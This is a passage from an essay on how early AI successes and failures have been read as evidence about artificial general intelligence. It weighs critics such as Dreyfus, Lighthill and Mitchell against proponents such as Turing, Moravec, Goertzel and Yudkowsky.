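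Bar-Hillel also tested the idea on a chess program. At a symposium in October 1967, he planned to say that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well may not play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, told the same audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard moves, taking about a second over each. On the tenth move he deliberately played something that no expert would recommend, and the program took a minute and a half to reply and blundered badly. This was only one game, but it was a sensible test, since playing standard openings well is weak evidence that a program can cope without them.

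### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, extended the complaint to AI as a whole. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the field for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties:

- A program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, programs were playing equally poor chess on a full board. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.
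- The same three researchers' Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work of logic in 1957. Their General Problem Solver followed two years later, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the basic problems in organizing such programs were still unsolved to some extent.
- Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved some school theorems. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus counted this as the first prediction to fail completely.
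- Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. The main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

The pattern does not fit everything in the survey. Dreyfus acknowledged that pattern recognition, such as reading handwriting, had no simple early successes, and it seems to have been hard from the start. But the other cases did fit, and Dreyfus measured them against what researchers in the field had expected.

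Two of those researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, a man climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon. The climber can report steady gains until he reaches the top, but climbing can't take him any further, and he can't tell this from his earlier gains.

Slow progress alone would not prove that AI researchers were like the man in the tree. Dreyfus contrasted climbing the tree with accelerating toward the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last but the same kind of effort keeps working. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he added that the man in the tree needs "entirely different techniques" rather than more effort. Dreyfus therefore needed a reason to think that AI research was like climbing the tree, and he looked for one in how people think.

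Dreyfus's clearest example is a chess player who says, while thinking aloud, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The player then works through possible moves one by one, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player is unlikely to have noticed the piece by checking every piece and its defenders. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board draws the player's attention to the right area, and he called this "zeroing in". He argued that people also grasp which features of a problem are essential, and that they can leave a word or situation ambiguous except where they need it to be precise. In his view, digital computers could do none of these three things because they work on separate, fully explicit pieces of data.

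This led him to divide intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His view of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, solving mazes by trial and error | Can do it |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Can do it |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Can do a little of it |
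| Informal activity | Translating natural language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | Cannot do it |

On this account, researchers had succeeded in the first two areas and wrongly assumed that the other two were of the same kind. Dreyfus concluded that the boundary was near and large advances in the other two areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus also compared AI to alchemy. Alchemists had got quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying to make gold from lead for centuries. But he pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, after they had given up alchemy and understood the nucleus of the atom. Both of his comparisons therefore describe using the wrong method to reach a goal that another method can reach. By 2012 he was making the stronger claim that there was no reason to think that researchers were making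 progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible. The argument from the first-step fallacy can support the first half of that claim, but it can't show that AI is impossible.

### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) answered in a long, angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early programs described in a 1963 anthology, and wrote about chess as if nothing had happened since the ten-year-old's victory. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had said only that no program *could yet* play amateur chess. Papert asked what, in that case, Dreyfus meant by a nearby boundary. He argued that if a good tournament player was on the near side, the boundary was no obstacle to most of what researchers wanted, and if such a player was on the far side, Dreyfus had put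 the boundary in the wrong place.

Papert's more general objection was that Dreyfus asked only whether computers could do something and ignored quantities. The machines were tiny, and nobody had shown that one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would fail in the same way. Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying they could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Even with only five legal moves per turn, fewer than the average in checkers, that means about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer exploring a million per second would need three years to choose a move. Dreyfus's 1972 book says "all plausible moves" instead, which is much more reasonable but blurs his distinction between checkers and chess.

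Papert thought that Dreyfus often mistook his own failure to imagine a program for proof that there couldn't be one. Dreyfus had argued that a machine could not use context to interpret words, because the context is itself made of words that need interpreting. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each number depends on the other, but any schoolchild can find both. Dreyfus also doubted that a robot could play table tennis, since MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that its builders had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that the same robot had caught a ball.

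Papert also denied that the field was stagnating. He thought AI was maturing as aviation had. Early aviators built whole airplanes and flew them, but later an expert on metals might make an important contribution without being able to build an airplane. He thought an outsider who looked only for intelligent machines would mistake AI's maturing for stagnation.

That may be true, but it doesn't help a funder much. If a maturing field and a stuck one look the same from outside, the funder has to ask insiders, and some of the most prominent had just made very bad predictions. Papert's reply is much stronger against the claim that the boundary was near, because a few small programs, some of them full of bugs, could not have shown where the limits of all digital computers lay.

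Later judges have mostly favored Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected to find his critique poor, but judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons" as an assessment of 1960s methods. He also found that AI researchers had barely responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues call the critique very prescient, and think it might have improved AI research if it had been less hostile. They find it awkward that an outside philosopher proved more reliable than the Dartmouth organizers, who by any reasonable standard should have been the better judges.

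Dreyfus's score depends heavily on what he meant by "digital computer". He often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, and Muehlhauser takes him to have meant one programmed with the rules and symbols of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about a lot. But he also wrote that machines with human flexibility "could not be digital computers", which is hard to read as a complaint about programming style. He quoted Claude Shannon's idea of a computer in which no single component does an easily described job. That idea describes neural networks quite well. These systems learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units, and today they run on digital computers.

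### The Lighthill report

Dreyfus had little power over research budgets, but the next major critic could influence them. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI, partly because of quarrels in the AI department at Edinburgh. The council published his report in 1973, along with replies and comments by others.

Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for reading print or guiding missiles. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", was supposed to be a bridge between them, and it included most of what people would now call attempts at general intelligence. He found some success in A and C but judged B a failure. He wrote that no part of the field had yet had the major impact researchers had promised.

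He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Papert's figures for the average number of legal moves, about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, show how it works:

| Moves ahead | Sequences in checkers | Sequences in chess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 6 | About 118,000 | 729 million |
| 10 | About 282 million | About 590 trillion |

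A program that examines every possible sequence of moves may do well on a small problem and be useless on a slightly larger one. Faster computers help little, since one a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead in chess. The program needs some way to ignore most of the possibilities. Lighthill thought the successful programs did this with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, which people had to enter by hand, and that nobody could enter enough to cover the world at large.

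The combinatorial explosion explains why early success may not carry over to harder cases. Dreyfus had to argue that the hard cases needed a different kind of thinking, but the combinatorial explosion can make a program fail even if they are only bigger versions of the easy ones. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, defined the first-step fallacy as assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine, and attributed the usual failure at the next step to the combinatorial explosion.

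John McCarthy, Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London on May 9, 1973. In a written reply, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific work, which was to study problem solving in its own right, apart from both practical uses and the human brain. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, since the Dartmouth organizers already understood that exhaustive search was inefficient. But Lighthill's complaint was that researchers still hadn't solved the problem seventeen years later.

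The British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. It restored the funding in the 1980s, after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. Lighthill had expected researchers to abandon category B within 25 years, by about 1998. They did not, although his report made the work harder to do in Britain for much of that time.

### Misleading names, and the charge of faith

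Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, who later chaired the 1984 panel on the "AI Winter", wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He attacked the habit of giving parts of programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

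Ambitious names help to explain why early progress looks greater than it is. A program that solves puzzles by rearranging symbols is a modest result, but describing it as a "general problem solver" that so far handles only puzzles makes it sound like a nearly complete AGI. McDermott did not want people to dismiss the whole field. He ended by saying that most AI researchers were responsible, and that other fields probably had faults just as bad.

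In 2012 the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made the harsher charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith, because believers have neither a sound logical argument nor adequate empirical evidence for it. The Singularity is a predicted event in which machines reach human intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves far beyond it. Bringsjord and his colleagues did not conclude that it would never happen. Since the Singularity begins with AGI, their charge also applies to people who are sure that AGI is near.

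The charge of relying on faith probably does fit some forecasters. It is a poor fit for those who moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, because faith doesn't usually respond to new results every few months. Those forecasters may well be overreacting to evidence instead.

### The case against neural networks

Neural networks are not hand-written sets of rules, so the skeptics of the 1960s and 1970s might seem to have little to say about them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in 2021 that people were making the old mistakes again. She described four fallacies:

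1. Progress on narrow tasks is progress along a continuum toward general intelligence. This is the first-step fallacy.
2. Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines. Machines beat people at chess long before they could walk across a cluttered room.
3. A machine has an ability because researchers use a human word for what it does. Mitchell took this from McDermott, and applied it to tests with names such as "reading comprehension". A system can score well on such a test without comprehending in the ordinary sense.
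4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without anything like a body, feelings or a social life.

The fourth is the most doubtful. It might be a fallacy or it might be true, and many psychologists and philosophers have argued over it without settling it. The first three are warnings about weak inferences, and they apply whatever the machine is made of.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, complains that he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem. His complaint is fair in that "a little more" sets no deadline, so no failure can refute the promise. Still, more data and computing power did solve many of the specific problems critics had raised, including many of the mistakes Marcus published as evidence against earlier language models. Someone who dismissed the promise completely would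 have been surprised more often than someone who half believed it.

### Claims that machines have overtaken

The skeptics' warnings against inferring from early success that the goal is near have held up better than their claims about what machines could not do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by relying heavily on very fast counting out, which Dreyfus thought would not be enough. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best go players with a method closer to how Dreyfus thought people play. A neural network picked out promising moves, and a search then examined where they led. So Dreyfus seems to have been right that the programs of the 1960s lacked something like zeroing in, but wrong that digital computers could not provide it.

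The fourth row of his table has not held up either. Computers now translate ordinary language, answer riddles and recognize distorted images. They can also interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, although nobody wrote down the sizes of pens and boxes for them. They learned what they needed from huge quantities of text, a possibility Bar-Hillel had not considered. Robots play table tennis against people. In mathematics, where Dreyfus mocked an early program for rediscovering a proof from about 300 AD, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

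The first-step fallacy is still bad reasoning. Bar-Hillel was right in 1959 that good machine translation was not close. The researchers who expected it soon were wrong by decades, and it came from methods very different from theirs. A skeptic can also say that the new achievements are more progress of a kind that won't lead to general intelligence. The skeptic may be right, but should then say what would count as a different kind of progress. Dreyfus more or less did this when he listed tasks that digital computers could not do, and computers now do many of them.

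### How much an early success is worth

Suppose someone gives a new method a 10% chance of eventually leading to AGI. Suppose also that methods that do lead to AGI have a 90% chance of producing an impressive early result. How much such a result should raise the 10% estimate depends on how often methods that don't lead to AGI produce one too.

| Chance that a dead end produces an early success | Chance of AGI after an early success | Chance of AGI without one |
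|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |

Climbing a tree is no evidence that trees lead to the moon, because people can climb them whether or not they do. If early success in AI were always like this, it would not be evidence for a method, but a lack of early success would not be evidence against one either, and skeptics could no longer cite poor early results. Anyone who thinks early failure should count against a method has to accept that early success would have counted at least a little in its favor.

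Judging by the 1960s, dead ends quite often succeed at first, which would put most early results near the middle row. A result that raises the estimate from 10% to 14% is real evidence, but Simon and Minsky were far more confident than that. The bottom row requires a success that a dead end would rarely produce. A program that plays one game well is a poor candidate, because there are many ways to write a program that can do only that. A single method that works on translation, mathematics and programming is a better candidate, as is a program that keeps working when someone does what Bar-Hillel did at the tenth move.

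Early trouble can mislead people too. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites. The proofs were correct, but they applied to simple networks, and people later built the larger ones behind most of what AI can do now. Many readers of the book had judged all neural networks by the simple ones, much as Papert had accused Dreyfus of judging all computers by the first small ones.

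## The proponents' case: past failure says little about eventual success

Proponents of AGI think many people have judged the whole field the way readers of Minsky and Papert's book judged neural networks. A project can fail because its builders lacked skill or money, their method was wrong, or the computers of the time were too weak. A later project might have none of these problems, and every project is bound to fail only if the goal itself is impossible.

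An editorial in *The New York Times* on October 9, 1903 shows how easily people treat early failure as evidence against eventual success. Samuel Langley's flying machine had just fallen into the Potomac River, and the writer suggested that a machine that really flew might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Their success doesn't show that AGI projects failed for reasons as temporary as Langley's, so proponents have had to explain those failures separately, and have done so in several ways.

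### Turing on generalizing from the wrong machines

The mathematician Alan Turing made an early version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before any AI projects had failed. People often said, seldom giving reasons, that no machine would ever have a sense of humor, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, nearly all of which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

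Turing blamed many of these limits on computers' small storage. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits. He thought a machine would need no more than about a billion, or 6,000 times as many, to do well at his imitation game. In this game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

This argument seems right as an answer to people in 1950. Nobody had designed looms or steam engines to think, so their failure to do so was hardly evidence about machines designed for that purpose. But the argument got weaker as researchers built such machines. By the time of Lighthill's report in 1973, a skeptic could point to seventeen years of programs that able people had tried and failed to make intelligent.

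Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He predicted that by about 2000 a machine with a billion digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Ordinary computers had that much storage by then, but programs that could play so well came later, so storage alone was evidently not enough.

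### Moravec on weak computers

Hans Moravec quantified the point about small machines. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that a severe shortage of computing power was distorting AI research and making some problems look much harder than they were. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated the size of the shortage from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do a similar job.

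1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, and does this about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer would therefore need to carry out a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second).
3. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

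Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously over those years, but researchers mostly used the gains to get cheaper machines and more of them. By his figures, the programs ran on hardware comparable in power to an insect's nervous system, about 100 million times too weak to think like a person. Their failure to do so was therefore no evidence that a computer couldn't.

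The estimate is rough. The third step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently. Ten years earlier, Moravec himself had put the brain at only 10 million MIPS. He offered Deep Blue as a check. Its special chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed about as plausible. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of making the estimate for Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, would more likely than not be enough, but he was very unsure of it.

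The argument can hold even if Moravec's figure was a thousand times too high, because the computers of 1975 would still have been 100,000 times too weak.

A more serious objection is that the founders of AI did not think hardware was the main problem. In their Dartmouth proposal, they granted that computers might be too slow and too small, but blamed "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". McCarthy still held this view half a century later. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them. If he was right, the early failures were failures of method, and faster machines would not have prevented them.

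McCarthy seems to have been right about some methods and Moravec about others. Because of the combinatorial explosion, even a computer 100 million times faster lets a chess program that examines every sequence of moves look only five or six moves further ahead. Weak hardware is therefore a poor explanation for that method's failures, but a much better one for the early failures of neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large network on two graphics processors and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The basic training technique dated from the 1980s. They also had a huge collection of labeled pictures and some newer techniques, so computing power was not the only reason they won, but a method that many researchers had written off became the leading one once computers could run it at a large enough scale.

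Blaming weak computers could excuse any failure unless someone says how powerful a computer has to be. Moravec gave a number, and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work that went on sale in 2022, can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, about ten times what he thought the brain needed. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so a project could still be short of power, but researchers are no longer limited to computing power equivalent to an insect's brain.

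If computers in 1970 were 100 million times too weak, as proponents argue, then critics who said it was too early to build a general intelligence were right, and so was a funder who refused to pay for one.

### Too early, all hype, and not fruitful

Wang and Goertzel were writing for critics who had heard such promises for fifty years. In their introduction to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, they tried to refute the common objections to AGI research, including the three that depend on its track record. Goertzel's preface supports their case by comparing the book's chapters with those he and Pennachin had collected a few years earlier. The earlier chapters offered mathematics that assumed almost unlimited computing power, and sketches of projects that had barely begun. The later ones connected some of that mathematics to practical designs, and Goertzel's own Novamente team now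 had specific mathematical and experimental results. He thought researchers had "a sufficiently rich intellectual toolkit" to make serious attempts at design and engineering.

The move from theory to experiments is a fair answer to anyone who thought AGI researchers were producing nothing. But the critics mostly wanted to see new abilities, and a project headed for a dead end can make the same move. Goertzel was not consistently careful to avoid hype. He wrote that the nearness of AGI "remains difficult to objectively predict", then said he was confident that a further volume in two or three years would show the field "yet further dramatically advanced".

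Wang is stricter in the current version of his online introduction. He regards any claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a particular year, as a personal opinion, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. He also warns that people who say an AGI system has some ability have often shown only one instance of it. Applying this standard to the proponents' demonstrations would remove a lot of the hype, but also some of the evidence of progress.

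Critics who say it is too early for AGI projects want researchers to develop separate abilities first and combine them later. Pennachin and Goertzel reply that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If they are right, researchers who wait for others to finish the parts may find that the parts don't fit together. Wang similarly names compatibility as the main difficulty for projects that build functions separately and connect them afterward.

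Their reply is a good reason for some researchers to study whole systems early, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to work soon. Waiting has also turned out better than the proponents predicted. Someone who waited until the 2020s could have started with language models, which can write programs, use other software and answer questions on almost any subject. These models owe little to the designs in the 2006 collections.

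### Goertzel's reply to Deutsch

In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress at all in six decades. Yet he was sure that AGI was possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and a brain is a physical object. He thought researchers lacked a philosophical theory of how people create new explanations. He considered it plausible that they needed only one idea to succeed, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

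Deutsch shows that someone can accept the skeptics' account of the record without accepting their conclusion. If a single idea is missing, sixty years without visible progress are weak evidence of how much work is left. The lack of progress also gives a funder no reason to pay for another program, since Deutsch's account implies that programming without the idea is futile.

Goertzel disagreed that a philosophical breakthrough was necessary. His reply, *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012), gave three explanations: computers were still too weak, AGI research had received very little money, and many complicated components were hard to integrate when the behavior of the whole depended sensitively on each of them.

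Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović developed the complaint about money in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. They accept that several large organizations, most notably DeepMind, have nominally worked on AGI, but they say "pure focused AGI development" has had little funding or promotion. They also think purely statistical approaches are unlikely to produce AGI. Their explanation is very hard to test, because they can say that any rich laboratory that fails was not really focused on AGI, and because almost all the money since 2012 has gone to the kind of approach they reject. Voss runs a company that is developing an alternative.

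Proponents can excuse almost any failure if they are free to choose among the explanations afterward. But each explanation implies a prediction, and some of these predictions can now be checked.

| Explanation for past failure | What to expect if it is right | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computers were too weak (Moravec, Goertzel) | Old methods improve greatly on faster machines | Neural networks did, exhaustive search did not |
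| There was too little money (Goertzel) | Progress speeds up as spending rises | It did, but computers and methods improved at the same time |
| A theory of explanation is missing (Deutsch) | Money and computing power achieve little without it | Machines gained many abilities without it, and people dispute how general they are |
| AGI is impossible | Some abilities stay out of reach permanently | Machines have acquired many abilities that skeptics put on such lists |

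The record since 2012 supports the explanations based on hardware and money over Deutsch's, at least for the abilities that machines have gained. It gives less support to Goertzel's own projects, because the extra money and computing power mostly helped people using a different method, and a proponent can be right about why the field was stuck while backing the wrong design.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no alarm

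Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, also denied that a lack of visible progress shows that AGI is far off, but for a different reason. He wanted people to start working on making AGI safe, not to fund its development. Some of them proposed waiting for a clear sign that AGI was coming, but Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such sign would appear.

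Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected AGI to produce many impressive but arguable results and nothing that would serve as such an alarm.

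He supported this with cases in which great scientists and inventors misjudged how close success was. They stand up fairly well, with some corrections:

- **Wilbur Wright** told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The evidence is Wright's own recollection at a banquet in 1908. He had made the remark after a discouraging season in which their glider produced far less lift than published tables had led them to expect.
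- **Enrico Fermi**, in Yudkowsky's telling, was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. The physicist Leo Szilard remembered Fermi calling it a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, saying ten percent. Ten percent may have been a reasonable estimate at the time. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said fission power would be fifty years off if it was possible at all, but he admits that he did not keep the source.
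- **Ernest Rutherford** called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933. Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about the only method he knew, which was to bombard atoms with particles.

Yudkowsky draws two lessons from such cases. The first is that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so an outsider's sense that nobody knows how to do it is poor evidence. The second is that researchers tend to judge the future by how hard their work is with current tools. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier.

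An obvious reply is that he chose technologies that worked. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but there are still no commercial fusion power plants. Predictions about AI have mostly been premature too. In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

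Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He notes that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier, and that such forecasts are sometimes correct. He claims that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether success is two years away or fifty. So the argument applies equally to people who are sure that AGI is distant and people who are sure that it is close.

To test whether experts had better grounds for confidence, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences like Bar-Hillel's in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a word refers to. The second prediction seems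 to have held for two years, but only narrowly, since language models reached about 90% in 2019. The researcher who made it deserves credit for being specific, but the rest of the panel's silence suggests that their talk of distant AGI was based on little detailed forecasting.

Yudkowsky's examples also contain evidence against part of his case. Wright and Fermi stopped being pessimistic before they succeeded. The Wrights tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel in the months after Wilbur's remark, and in 1902 they made hundreds of controlled glides with a new machine. By the spring of 1939, experiments by Fermi and others had shown that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. In both cases, partial progress was a good guide a year or more before success for people who knew what to measure. Most of the world missed it because only a few people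 had the evidence or understood it.

His prediction about the public has been more accurate. He listed three things that leading scientists said would convince them that AGI was imminent, including an AI that seemed really smart in conversation. Millions of people now talk with such systems every day. Some experts are convinced that AGI is imminent, but the median expert in the 2026 survey still expected it around 2050.

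### Rolling a die, and paying for the rolls

A reader commenting on the essay imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. Before each roll, including the one that succeeds, the expected number of rolls remaining is twenty, however many have already failed. Such a die should produce a long run of failures with no sign of progress. If AGI depends on an unpredictable insight, its history could look the same.

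But people who roll a die know that one of its faces is a 1. Nobody knew in 1956 that any affordable amount of research would produce AGI, and each failure was at least a slight reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky also argued that a secret project might be far ahead of the published work. Another reader, who expected AGI later than he did, objected similarly that the absence of any sign of such a project is still weak evidence against its existence.

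Even a certain success can be a bad investment if it comes late. In 1842 the British government stopped funding Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, an unfinished mechanical calculator that had cost it about £17,000. Babbage had meanwhile designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer, but he never built that either. He was right that such a machine was possible, and engineers built general-purpose computers in the 1940s. A minister who fully accepted his argument could still have refused him the money, because the country would have waited about a hundred years for the result.

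## The argument that a half-built general intelligence has little to show

In 1832 Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, assembled about a seventh of the calculating section of the government-funded Difference Engine. This portion worked, doing the same kind of arithmetic that the whole machine would have done, on a smaller scale. Some AGI researchers think that a general intelligence, by contrast, may do almost nothing even when more than half of its parts are in place.

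Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argued in a blog post, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, that a half-built general intelligence has little to show. They were building OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente. They began by observing that people broadly agree on the kinds of tests that make sense for a finished AGI, though they disagree about which is best. One such test is Turing's imitation game, and another is whether a robot can enroll at a university and pass the same courses as the human students. But there is no accepted test for a system that is a quarter or half of the way there.

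Candidate tests include learning an unfamiliar video game, answering questions about a story, passing an elementary school reading curriculum, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For each, some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others think a team could game the test with a program built for that one purpose. The only way to find out is for many people to try hard, for a long time, to game it. Goertzel and Wigmore considered whether researchers had just not been clever enough to find the right test, but suspected that something about general intelligence might make such a test impossible.

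### From synergy to tricky synergy

They call a property of a system *tricky* if a small change in the details of the system's construction can destroy it. Their basic hypothesis is that general intelligence is tricky, at least for machines with limited computing power.

They suggest that one source of trickiness is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level AGI arises only when several components work together, such as OpenCog's different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. They imagine an AGI that has human-level ability with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. The number ten is only illustrative, and they say the same thing might happen in a system with continuously varying quantities instead of separate parts.

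The post contains no mathematics, but a simple model shows how much cooperation the illustration requires. Suppose that everything a mind does needs a particular group of its ten components, that every possible group of a given size is equally useful, and that a group is useless if any member is missing. This is the share of abilities that an unfinished system would have:

| Components in place | Each works alone | Groups of two | Groups of five |
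|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 2% |

If components mostly work in pairs, a system with six of them has a third of its final abilities, and a decent test should detect that. Only the last column looks like what Goertzel and Wigmore describe. The parts of a mind plausibly help each other, but their illustration needs a stronger assumption, roughly that most abilities use half of those parts at once.

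Progress would still be measurable even then, because a score that rises from 2% to 22% to 50% shows improvement. So they add a stronger hypothesis, called tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any given task, some narrow program is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six can. They think this might be true because a component that has to work with nine others must meet their requirements as well as solve its own problem, which probably makes it both more complicated and harder to build than a stand-alone program. In OpenCog, they had found that fitting a process tightly into the system tended to take more work than preparing a similar one for use on its own.

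The six-component system therefore fails the video game test, which a program written for video games passes. The test ranks a program that is nowhere near AGI above a system that is more than halfway there, and so does a test of any other single task.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results", because a project without them may still be on the right path. They also wrote, "We haven't proved anything here". They denied wanting to avoid tests of their own work, and said they would love to have a rigorous measure to show skeptics and funders.

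Proponents of this argument compare an unfinished AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which they say may not be much use. This seems doubtful. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Afterward Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. Losing an important component thus left many of his abilities intact. A defender could reply that he had grown up with the component in place, so his case is a poor guide to a mind that never had it.

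### What readers objected

One reader, Josh Jordan, asked why the Hutter Prize wasn't a good measure. The prize rewards programs that compress a large extract from Wikipedia. A program that can guess what comes next has less to store, and guessing well about an encyclopedia takes some knowledge of the world. Goertzel answered that people would make small gains by tweaking existing compression programs. He thought a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do really well, but that there might be no feasible progress in between. He admitted that the whole discussion was "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy".

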